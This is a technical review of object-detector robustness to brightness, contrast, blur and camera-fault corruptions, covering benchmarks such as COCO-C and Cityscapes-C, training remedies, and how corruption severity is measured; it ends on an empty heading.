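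A detector's anchors can cause it to miss an object after a tiny change in the image. After setting aside obvious causes such as blur and occlusion, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, traced most of the remaining momentary misses to improper behaviour at the boundaries of anchor boxes. This could happen, for example, when a square object approaches the camera and the detector has square anchors 128 and 256 pixels wide. When the object is 140 pixels wide, the smaller anchor overlaps it with an IoU of 0.84. At 181 pixels, each anchor has an IoU of only 0.5, and a little noise may be enough to push the confidence below the threshold. Hosoya and colleagues report that choosing positive examples better during training corrects the problem. If so, some flicker that looks like sensitivity to light comes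 from how the detector learned to use its anchors.

Adjacent frames are not always nearly identical, though. Two of the 11 videos come from KITTI, whose cameras recorded ten frames a second, and a car at city speed travels about a metre between frames. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) paired one frame from each video with up to ten frames on either side, roughly 0.3 seconds each way. To screen out such differences, four annotators rejected pairs with significant motion, a changed background or a change in blur. They kept 81% of the pairs from the videos used to test detectors.

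Shankar and colleagues scored each detector on the chosen frames and again using, for each one, the similar neighbouring frame where the detector did worst. The last two columns give scores for the box alone, ignoring the class. R-FCN, another two-stage detector, ran on a different subset of the videos, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other two.

| Detector | mAP, chosen frame | mAP, worst neighbour | Boxes only, chosen frame | Boxes only, worst neighbour |
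|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 50-layer network | 62.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 64.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, 101-layer network | 63.1 | 50.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| R-FCN, 101-layer network | 79.4 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 |

The drop of 12 to 16 points, on pictures that people consider alike, is measured on the worst of about 20 frames, so even rare failures count. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of missing an object in each frame, it would miss that object in at least one of 20 frames 18% of the time. The worst-frame score is right for a system that acts on single frames but too pessimistic for one that combines them.

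The drop for boxes alone is nearly as large, so confusion between classes cannot be the whole explanation. Training on artificial changes, such as blur, noise or altered contrast, didn't help much, at least for image classifiers. Classifiers trained with one such change lost 15.6 points between the chosen video frame and its worst neighbour, while ordinary ones lost 15.0.

### Small changes that helped

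Tung and colleagues also tried to make the detectors more consistent by editing every frame before detection. The edits included unsharp masking, which is the sharpness formula with a factor above 1, WebP compression at a low quality setting of 30, and gamma correction. Gamma correction replaces a pixel value *x* with 255 · (*x*/255)^*γ*, which brightens dark areas without clipping when *γ* is below 1. With *γ* = 0.7, 60 becomes 93 and 120 becomes 150. The table gives the change in consistency and then in mAP, in percentage points averaged over the videos.

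| Edit | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsharp mask | +3.6 / +2.0 | +2.6 / +3.2 | +3.0 / +8.3 | +1.1 / +3.6 |
| WebP | +0.6 / +1.5 | +0.5 / +1.8 | +0.7 / +0.5 | +0.4 / +0.5 |
| WebP and unsharp mask | +5.1 / +3.2 | +3.0 / +4.1 | +3.2 / +8.6 | +1.3 / +3.9 |
| Gamma correction | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / −0.5 | +0.4 / −0.7 | +0.1 / −0.1 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0 / +2.1 | −0.3 / +2.4 | 0 / −0.6 | −0.6 / −1.1 |
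| Mirroring | −5.3 / −19.3 | −5.4 / −19.4 | −7.3 / −25.5 | −10.1 / −28.4 |

Sharpening helped all four detectors, so detectors do not always do best on the original frame. Perhaps these videos were a little soft to begin with. A sweep that only degrades images would miss this, and the tester could mistake a camera's poor tuning for a weakness of the detector. The tester should also include a few settings that might improve the image, such as sharpness factors of 1.5 and 2.

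The gains from WebP are small, and Tung and colleagues give no margin of error for the averages. Heavy compression usually causes missed objects, so it would be rash to compress a car's video to improve detection. Gamma correction raised accuracy by 0.1 points for Faster R-CNN and lowered it by at most 0.7 for the others, although Tung and colleagues write that it made accuracy worse. They don't give the value of *γ*, and a mild setting would explain the small changes.

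The result for mirroring is suspicious. Detectors are normally trained on mirrored images too, so a mirrored street should be as easy for them as the original. Mirroring also destroys no detail, which counts against Tung and colleagues' suggestion that it degrades the structure of the image's features. A mistake in the test seems more likely, such as flipping the images but not the boxes. The other edits don't move any objects, so leaving the boxes in place would not affect their results.

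### Flips behind an unchanged average

Smoothing and sharpening each raised Faster R-CNN's mAP by about 2 points, even though they are opposite edits. They may well have helped the detector find different people in the videos. An edit's effect depends on the object and its surroundings. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows detectors missing a person who stands beside a light pole or in front of a dark vehicle.

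The brightness formula alone can have opposite effects on two objects in the same picture. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with a pixel value of 20, stands in front of a hedge with a value of 40. Multiplying by 1.5 widens the difference from 20 to 30. Another pedestrian, in a white coat with a value of 230, stands in front of a wall at 180. The same multiplication clips both coat and wall to 255, and the coat's outline disappears. The detector may start detecting the first pedestrian and stop detecting the second.

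Now take 100 pedestrians, of whom the detector finds 80 on the clean images and 80 after brightening.

| | Found after brightening | Missed after brightening |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the clean image | 72 | 8 |
| Missed on the clean image | 8 | 12 |

Recall is 80% both before and after brightening, even though the detector lost eight of the 80 pedestrians it had found and gained eight it had missed. The gains do not make up for the losses if the lost pedestrians are crossing in front of the car and the gained ones are far down the pavement.

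Applying Tung and colleagues' formula to each clean image and its brightened copy gives (100 − 8 − 8)/100 = 84%, which reveals the flips. Their own comparison would not reveal them, because it pairs each edited frame with the next. If brightening makes the detector miss the same eight pedestrians in every frame, the score between frames can still be perfect. That score measures flicker, which is often brief enough for a tracker to fill in, whereas low sun or a badly set camera can make the detector miss the same pedestrian for as long as the condition lasts.

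Counting flips in a sweep takes little work because the original boxes are sufficient, whereas video needs identity labels to show which person is which. The tester only has to save which labelled objects the detector found at each strength and report losses and gains separately.

Comparing losses with gains helps to separate general harm from instability near the threshold. Eight losses and eight gains are no evidence that brightening makes detection worse overall. With 16 losses and two gains, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 760 tries, assuming that the pedestrians are independent of each other. Even when losses and gains balance, it is worth examining each lost pedestrian, especially if the detector must tolerate any change that people tolerate.

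## The COCO-C and Cityscapes-C benchmarks

Detectors can only be compared if everyone tests them on the same altered images and uses the same score. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a shared set of images and a score for image classifiers with ImageNet-C, which applies 75 alterations, or "corruptions", to ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to detectors.

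The 75 corruptions are 15 types at five severity levels, in four groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 types of image corruption to the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and the validation images of COCO and Cityscapes to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. They forbid training on any of these types, in order to measure how well a detector performs on changes it wasn't trained on. They supply four other types, including Gaussian blur, for tuning detectors.

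### One score for 75 conditions

The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). With *P*(*c*, *s*) for the detector's AP under corruption *c* at severity *s*, it is

mPC = (sum of *P*(*c*, *s*) over all 15 corruptions and 5 levels) / 75

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is this score divided by the AP on clean images. The figures below are for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, in place of the original VGG-16.

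| Benchmark | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

On COCO-C the ratio is 18.2/36.3, or 50.1%. The published 50.2% probably comes from unrounded scores. The detector kept half of its accuracy on COCO-C but only a third on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues link the larger loss to the many small objects in street scenes, which fits Borji's result for blur. PASCAL-C is harder to compare with the other two because it uses AP at an IoU of 0.5, while they average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

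RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same ResNet-50 backbone, kept 50.1% of its clean performance on COCO-C, almost the same as Faster R-CNN. This suggests that the number of stages matters little for average robustness. Michaelis and colleagues did not test SSD.

### The brightness and contrast operations

The Python machine learning library yamle includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C corruption code. Michaelis and colleagues modified the original code to accept images of any size, so the brightness and contrast settings should be identical in COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

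For brightness, the code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where the value is the largest of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 to the value for levels 1 to 5, clips the result at 1 and converts back. A grey pixel gains the same amount in all three channels. Hue and saturation stay fixed, so the channels of a coloured pixel grow by the same factor, and a dark red of (60, 30, 30) becomes about (86, 43, 43) at level 1.

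For contrast, the code uses the usual formula, with a separate mean for each colour channel and a factor of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The table shows how both operations change an edge between grey values of 120 and 180.

| Level | Brightness added | Greys that turn white | Step after brightening | Contrast factor | Step after contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 230 and above | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
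| 2 | 51 | 204 and above | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| 3 | 76.5 | 179 and above | 58.5 | 0.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 102 | 153 and above | 33 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 5 | 127.5 | 128 and above | 7.5 | 0.05 | 3 |

All five brightness settings make the image brighter, so a detector could score well on the benchmark and still fail at dusk. Brightening also leaves this edge almost intact up to level 3. An edge between pixel values of 60 and 120 stays fully intact even at level 5, because neither value clips.

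The contrast test is much harsher. It skips factors between 1 and 0.4, where most ordinary losses of contrast lie. The example filter whose output reached zero at a contrast of one third would already output zero at level 2. In a dense fog with *β* = 0.02 per metre, the haze formula gives a contrast factor of 0.82 at 10 metres, 0.4 at 46 metres and 0.05 at 150 metres. Level 5 therefore shows a pedestrian 10 metres away with as little contrast as that fog would leave at 150 metres.

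The benchmark changes sharpness only by blurring images. Defocus blur averages over a disk with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, motion blur smears the image along a line, and glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels. Because the benchmark never sharpens an image, it cannot measure gains from sharpening like those of Tung and colleagues' four detectors, or the harm from an over-sharpening ISP.

A further problem with zoom blur is that it moves objects but not their labelled boxes. It averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, up to about 10% larger at level 1 and 30% at level 5, and enlarging an image pushes objects away from its centre. At level 1, a car 50 pixels wide and 500 pixels to the side of the centre moves by about 25 pixels on average. A detector that puts its box in the middle of the smear gets an IoU of about one third, which counts as a miss. Some of the harm attributed to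 zoom blur therefore comes from misplaced labels.

### Brightness and contrast against noise, blur and weather

Michaelis and colleagues published the results for each corruption as curves, without a table of values. The nearest numerical rankings come from two later studies of street images, both using Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on Cityscapes-C. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) applies the 15 corruptions and the four extra ones to BDD100K, a large collection of American dashboard-camera images. The table gives AP averaged over the five levels.

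| Images | Cityscapes-C | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| Brightness | 32.0 | 40.3 |
| Fog | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Contrast | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| Motion blur | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Defocus blur | 17.2 | 27.9 |
| JPEG compression | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Frost | 12.3 | 39.0 |
| Snow | 2.2 | 38.1 |
| Impulse noise | 1.1 | 24.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 25.8 |

Brightness was the second mildest of the 15 corruptions on Cityscapes-C, after elastic distortion, and the mildest of the 19 on BDD100K. Contrast was the fourth mildest on Cityscapes-C and the eighth mildest on BDD100K. In both studies, brightness and contrast did less harm than any kind of noise or blur.

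The order of the other corruptions is less stable. With snow added, the detector found almost nothing on Cityscapes-C but lost only 5 points on BDD100K. One likely reason is the training data. Cityscapes shows clear conditions, whereas BDD100K includes snow, rain and night, so a detector trained on BDD100K has already learned from degraded images. The two studies may also differ in image size and in how they compute AP. A ranking from one set of street images may therefore not hold for another.

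Michaelis and colleagues suggest that brightness changes have a mild effect because they preserve local structure, even though they alter nearly every pixel. Fog also alters nearly every pixel and preserves local structure, while impulse noise alters few pixels but destroys the structure around them. On PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its accuracy under corruptions that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Their explanation agrees with the arithmetic for filters with balanced weights.

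The ranking also depends on the corruption strengths the benchmark's designers chose. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels at level 1 and 97 at level 5, so at level 5 it obscures a step of 60 grey levels. If the contrast factors had run from 0.9 to 0.5, contrast loss might well have looked as harmless as brightening. The finding that contrast loss harms detectors more than brightening applies to contrast factors of 0.4 and below.

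mPC is nearly useless for judging brightness or contrast alone, because each supplies only a fifteenth of the score. On Cityscapes-C, leaving out the three kinds of noise would raise Lee and colleagues' mPC from 15.4 to 19.0, although the detector's response to brightness and contrast changes would be the same.

### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues tried stylised training as a remedy. A style-transfer program gives each training photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting but keeps the objects in place, so the bounding boxes remain valid. They hoped the detector would rely less on texture and more on shape. They trained Faster R-CNN on standard images, on stylised images alone, and on both together. Each table cell gives clean AP followed by mPC.

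| Training images | PASCAL-C | COCO-C | Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised only | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Training only on stylised images lowered the detector's COCO score by 14.8 points on clean images, and also lowered its score on corrupted ones. Its rPC still rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion than the corrupted score. Someone who compared detectors by rPC alone would therefore choose the worse one.

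Training on both sets raised mPC on all three benchmarks, by 5 points on Cityscapes-C, but lowered scores on clean images by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the combined set is twice as large and the same number of passes through it takes twice as many training steps. Training a detector on standard images for equally many steps would show whether it does.

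The benefit outside the benchmark is less clear. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on nighttime images. This test is relevant because their brightness corruption never darkens images.

| Test | Standard training | Both |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
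| Foggy Cityscapes, *β* = 0.01 | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, *β* = 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 |

The large gains are in artificial fog. On real photographs the gains are a point or less, and the rain and snow sets contain only 725 images each. Many of the "rainy" images show little more than a wet road. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial corruptions is connected to robustness to natural ones, and the direction of every result supports this, although the effect on real photographs is small.

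It is also uncertain how much stylised training helps with brightness and contrast. Lee and colleagues list a stylised detector that scores 31.9 under brightness and 22.7 under contrast, slightly below their standard detector. However, they may have reused an older model from Michaelis and colleagues, who report the same clean score (36.3) and mPC (17.2) for training on both sets. If so, the stylised detector's lower clean score reflects a weaker starting point. It kept 88% of its clean score under brightness and 63% under contrast, while the standard detector kept 76% and 57%.

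### Training on changes like those in the test

A more direct remedy is to alter the training images in the same ways as the test images. Michaelis and colleagues, citing earlier work on classifiers, object that a network trained on some distortions often fails on others. Lee and colleagues' results can be used to check this. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes with standard images, with random photometric distortion, and with their own method, OA-DG. OA-DG applies different alterations to different parts of an image, alters objects less if they don't stand out clearly, and trains the network to respond similarly to the original and the altered copy.

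| Images | Standard | Photometric distortion | OA-DG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| Brightness | 32.0 | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Fog | 29.8 | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| Contrast | 24.1 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Glass blur | 16.5 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| All 15 (mPC) | 15.4 | 16.9 | 21.8 |

Photometric distortion during training removed about two thirds of the loss caused by brightness changes. It helped much less with contrast, perhaps because the benchmark's contrast factors are lower than those used in training. It did almost nothing for noise, and it made the detector worse under glass blur. These results are good evidence for the objection, since only the training images differ between the first two columns.

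SSD's original training recipe included photometric distortion, which complicates any comparison with Faster R-CNN. The result also gives an estimate of how much this distortion matters. Its effect under brightness changes is seven points, far more than the difference between RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO-C. The estimate comes from a newer Faster R-CNN, so the effect on the original SSD and Faster R-CNN could be larger or smaller.

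Many detectors are routinely trained with photometric distortion, which changes brightness and contrast. Both are among the 15 corruption types that the benchmark forbids in training. Detectors in the same comparison can therefore differ widely in how much they were trained on the kinds of changes being tested.

OA-DG improved results under every corruption in the table, so broader training can help against more kinds of corruption. The detector's AP was still only about 8 under Gaussian noise and 6 under snow. In a separate test on varied driving images, OA-DG raised AP by 7.7 points on sunny days but only 3.6 on clear nights. Part of the apparent robustness at night may therefore come from the detector being better overall.

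Training can raise a detector's average AP while making it worse on some corruptions. Kotyan and Vargas searched for the small pixel changes that confuse the network most, then trained it to compute similar features for the original and the altered image. Average AP over the 19 corruptions rose from 31.1 to 36.7. AP rose by 14 points on contrast and 6 on brightness, but it fell from 38.1 to 28.0 on snow and from 33.3 to 27.2 on fog, which would give a carmaker in a snowy country good reason to reject the method.

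The same doubt applies to *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Early in training, its method keeps the first-stage filters whose outputs change least when the image is altered, and replaces the others with flipped and rearranged copies. This lowered the ImageNet-C error score of a classifier trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, from 72.8 to 68.1. On ten corruptions outside ImageNet-C, the same classifier's error rose from 74.8 to 75.4. Most of the other convolutional classifiers also improved more on ImageNet-C than on the new corruptions, though VGG19 improved more on the new ones.

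A gain on artificially corrupted images may not carry over to real street images. Yang and colleagues tested their method on Mask2Former, a network that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The method raised the network's score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 40.8 to 47.1. On ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the network's average went from 47.1 to 46.9, and its score at night fell from 25.5 to 23.7. Another network, however, gained 3.8 points on ACDC.

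### Detectors after 2019

The 2019 scores still compare better with recent ones than one might expect. The next table compares them with the scores that Yang and colleagues obtained on COCO-C in 2026 without their own method. Hybrid Task Cascade (HTC) was the strongest detector in the 2019 comparison and had extra training data. YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s are small, fast one-stage detectors.

| Detector | Tested by | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
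|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest network | Michaelis and colleagues | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| HTC | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| RetinaNet | Yang and colleagues | 36.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 47% |
| YOLOv5s | Yang and colleagues | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
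| YOLOv8s | Yang and colleagues | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

The detectors' clean AP scores span 14 points, but corruption lowers every score by 18 to 21 points. Michaelis and colleagues noticed this pattern among versions of Faster R-CNN. A stronger underlying network raised clean AP and mPC by about the same amount, and each corruption except blur lowered AP by a roughly fixed amount. The rPC then rises because the same loss is a smaller fraction of a higher clean score. By this measure YOLOv8s is a better detector than the Faster R-CNN of 2019, but corruption lowers its AP by at least as many points.

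The two Faster R-CNN rows with ResNet-50 also show how much scores vary between laboratories. The 2026 version scores 1.3 points higher on clean images and 0.7 points lower on corrupted ones. Yang and colleagues' method improved Faster R-CNN's mPC by 0.7 points, so comparing numbers across papers would not reveal that gain. The 2.2-point gain for YOLOv5s is easier to trust, though the method lowered that model's score on clean images by 0.7 points.

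Newer detectors also lose accuracy on degraded images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the accuracy of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a transformer detector that needs no non-maximum suppression, fell steadily as severity rose on COCO images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests the same four families on a different set of alterations, COCO-Degradation. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), the accuracy of YOLO-World, a detector that takes the names of the objects to find as text, fell with severity for nearly all 15 corruptions in COCO-C.

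### Camouflaged animals

Brightness and contrast changes can do far less harm than they do on Cityscapes-C. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tested networks that find camouflaged animals and mark their pixels instead of drawing a box. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the marked area and the true area, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect. The table shows average Dice scores over five levels for two of the networks.

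| Images | SINet-v2 | PFNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.734 | 0.681 |
| Brightness | 0.731 | 0.649 |
| Contrast | 0.729 | 0.646 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.566 | 0.477 |
| Motion blur | 0.549 | 0.530 |

SINet-v2 lost less than 1% of its score under brightness and contrast changes but 25% under motion blur. PFNet lost about 5% under each photometric change.

The settings explain part of this. Sayem multiplied brightness and contrast by factors from 0.85 down to 0.30. The strongest contrast reduction therefore matches level 2 in ImageNet-C, and three of the five contrast levels are milder than any in ImageNet-C. The brightness test complements COCO-C because it darkens images, while COCO-C brightens them.

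The result is still surprising, because a camouflaged animal differs only faintly from its surroundings and, by the filter arithmetic, faint outlines vanish first when contrast drops. Sayem suggests that batch normalisation makes the networks partly insensitive to such changes, but when it uses stored averages, it cannot cancel a change in a single test image. Training on camouflaged animals may have led the networks to preserve faint edges, much as training on low-contrast images would. If so, a street detector trained mostly on well-lit cars may not be as tolerant of reduced contrast.

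Sayem's network, RobustCODLite, kept 92.3% of its clean score across all conditions, the best of the four networks tested. Its training images contained the same eight corruptions as the test, at the first four of the five levels. When trained without them, it kept 86.5%, slightly less than SINet-v2's 87.7%. The study tested no other corruptions, so RobustCODLite's lead is evidence only that it handles the types it was trained on.

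## Camera faults and the measurement of severity

The ImageNet-C operations are general stress tests that are not designed around a particular camera. *real worldbenchmark* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the project page of a study by a different group from the one behind SSD, presents the study's sixteen corruptions, which imitate camera damage or processing errors at five severity levels each. Their list, *real word corruptions*, sorts the faults by where they arise.

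| Location | Faults |
|---|---|
| Camera | fog, blocked lens, damaged focus motor, damaged CCD sensor, damaged CMOS sensor |
| ISP | too little black-level correction, too much black-level correction, lens shading, white balance, bad pixels, colour interpolation, gamma, colour space conversion |
| Circuit board | synchronisation, memory, wiring |

Most of the ISP faults change brightness, contrast or colour, and three of them show how differently such changes can affect the same picture.

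### Gamma, black level and white balance

Gamma correction fits the image to a display by raising pixel values to a fixed power. If the ISP uses the wrong power, the result is the correct image with a second gamma change applied, 255 · (*x*/255)^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 means no fault. Black and white stay the same, but all values between them change. With *γ* = 2, a dark coat at 20 and a hedge at 40 become 2 and 6, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 to about 5. A van at 200 and a sky at 240 become 157 and 226, so their difference grows from 40 to 69.

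Black-level faults arise earlier. A sensor gives a small positive reading even in darkness, and the ISP has to subtract it while the values are still proportional to light. The table shows how three dark pixels change if the ISP subtracts 1% of the sensor's range too little or too much, assuming a display curve that raises light to the power 1/2.2.

| | Coat | Shadow | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 30 | 40 |
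| Too little subtracted | 36 | 42 | 49 |
| Too much subtracted | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Too little black-level correction makes the shadows grey, and too much merges the coat with the shadow behind it. A brighter pixel at 186 changes by less than 2 in either case. Subtracting a constant from the finished photograph imitates this fault poorly, because it darkens bright pixels as much as dark ones. A better method would be to introduce the fault at the very beginning and then run the image through a software copy of the camera's processing, as Bielova (2019) describes for noise in *A Digital Image Processing Pipeline for Modelling of Realistic Noise*.

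Buzzelli (2023) defines automatic white balance as correcting an image to look as if a reference light had lit the scene. To do this, the ISP multiplies red, green and blue by separate factors. If red ends up 20% too high and blue 20% too low, a grey road with channel values of 100, 100 and 100 becomes 120, 100 and 80. A filter that subtracts blue from red would give 0 for the road in the correct image and 40 in the faulty one. Brightening all three channels by 20% would leave the filter's response at 0, so a detector could tolerate changes in brightness and still react strongly to a colour cast.

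### Twelve detectors and sixteen faults

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran twelve detectors (one-stage, two-stage and transformer) on altered images from COCO and BDD100K. All sixteen faults were a threat, and those that change colours did the most harm. The colour filter above suggests one reason, though the group did not test it.

One-stage and two-stage detectors were more likely than transformer detectors to miss objects. The group still recommends one-stage detectors for software that has to work in several settings. This recommendation is compatible with the finding, because missed objects are only one kind of error.

 

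The number of stages in a detector made little difference on the ImageNet-C operations, even for more elaborate detectors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several rounds, each kept about 47% of its clean AP, the same share as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

Detectors with a high mAP on clean images did not always cope with the camera faults, and existing methods for making detectors more robust helped only to a limited extent. The group's score is harder to interpret. According to *systematic evaluation results*, it is a corruption error averaged over the five severity levels and then over the two sets of images. This average is informative only if the levels form a sensible scale.

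This group calls its altered COCO images COCO-C, a name Michaelis and colleagues had already used for theirs. The two sets have almost no operations in common, so readers also need to know which benchmark a score comes from.

### Three ways to measure a change

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues used three metrics to measure how much an image at each severity level differs from its clean original.

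The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the differences between corresponding pixels. If *e* is the root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives large differences more weight, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255/*e*)

in decibels (dB). A lower value means a stronger change. An error of 25.5 gives 20 dB, and every doubling of the error takes off about 6 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* in the clean image, and *μ′* and *σ′* in the altered one, it is

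SSIM = (2*μμ′* + *C*₁)/(*μ*² + *μ′*² + *C*₁) · (2*c* + *C*₂)/(*σ*² + *σ′*² + *C*₂)

where *c* is the covariance of the two windows, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants (6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images). The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that higher values mean stronger changes.

LPIPS, a learned metric of perceptual similarity, runs two images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their features. It is 0 for identical images and rises as they diverge.

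PSNR and SSIM can disagree completely. The next table applies four ImageNet-C settings to a patch that is half 80 and half 120.

| Change | Step at the edge | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 25.5 | 40 | 20.0 | 0.97 |
| Add 127.5 | 40 | 6.0 | 0.74 |
| Contrast 0.4 | 16 | 26.5 | 0.72 |
| Contrast 0.05 | 2 | 22.6 | 0.21 |

Adding 127.5 is by far the strongest change by PSNR, although it leaves the edge intact. The strongest change by SSIM is the contrast factor of 0.05, which nearly erases the edge. SSIM gives the more useful ranking here for a filter that responds to edges.

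### What "robust at level 3" means

Becker and colleagues applied three families of changes to COCO images. The first is the ImageNet-C family with its four extra operations. The second has 24 distortions from research on how people judge picture quality, in the version used by ARNIQA, a program that rates image quality. The third imitates the camera faults described by Liu, Wang and colleagues. Becker and colleagues reimplemented this third family from the published descriptions, so its levels may differ from the originals. The table gives the PSNR in dB at each level.

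| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| ARNIQA brighten | 29.3 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| ARNIQA darken | 36.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| ARNIQA linear contrast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 0.9 | 31.3 |
| Gamma fault | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Too little black-level correction | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
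| Too much black-level correction | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| White-balance fault | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |

At level 3, the typical pixel error is 58 for ImageNet-C brightness, 33 for ARNIQA's brightening, 9 for the white-balance fault and 3 for ARNIQA's linear contrast change. A detector described as "robust at level 3" could therefore have been tested on a severe change or on almost no change.

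The same severity level can differ in strength even between corruptions with the same name. ARNIQA's Gaussian blur at level 3 has a PSNR of 27.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.16, about as strong as ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur at level 1 (27.5 dB and 0.17). ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the image unchanged.

For the gamma fault, a detector that passes one level would not necessarily pass the levels below it. Level 2 is the weakest and level 1 is stronger than level 3, probably because *γ* crosses 1. If the five levels used *γ* = 0.5, 1.1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a pixel value of 100 would become 160, 91, 39, 15 and 6. Level 1 would then brighten the image and level 3 would darken it, so passing one would be weak evidence of passing the other. A tester should split such a scale into two sweeps, one in each direction from *γ* = 1.

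The PSNR of 0.9 dB for ARNIQA's linear contrast change looks like the result of a software bug. It corresponds to a typical pixel error of 230 out of a possible 255. Even turning an ordinary photograph completely white would give about 4 dB, so no plausible contrast setting could produce 0.9 dB. The bug could be in the contrast operation or in the measurement. Either way, the images at levels 1 and 2 may be just as damaged as those at level 4, so a detector that does well at level 3 and fails at level 4 could wrongly appear to have a breaking point between them.

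Five other ARNIQA distortions, including impulse noise and colour shift, stay at 50 dB at every level. Becker and colleagues use this value for images that are practically unchanged or beyond the metric's range. If the images are practically unchanged, any detector would pass those tests at level 5.

The two families' Gaussian blurs have almost the same PSNR, 24.2 to 24.3 dB, and similar LPIPS values, 0.30 and 0.32, but their values for 1 − SSIM are 0.202 and 0.009. This gap suggests that the software computed SSIM differently for the two families, perhaps with different constants, so PSNR and LPIPS are safer for comparing them.

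### Why a small change in PSNR can hide an object

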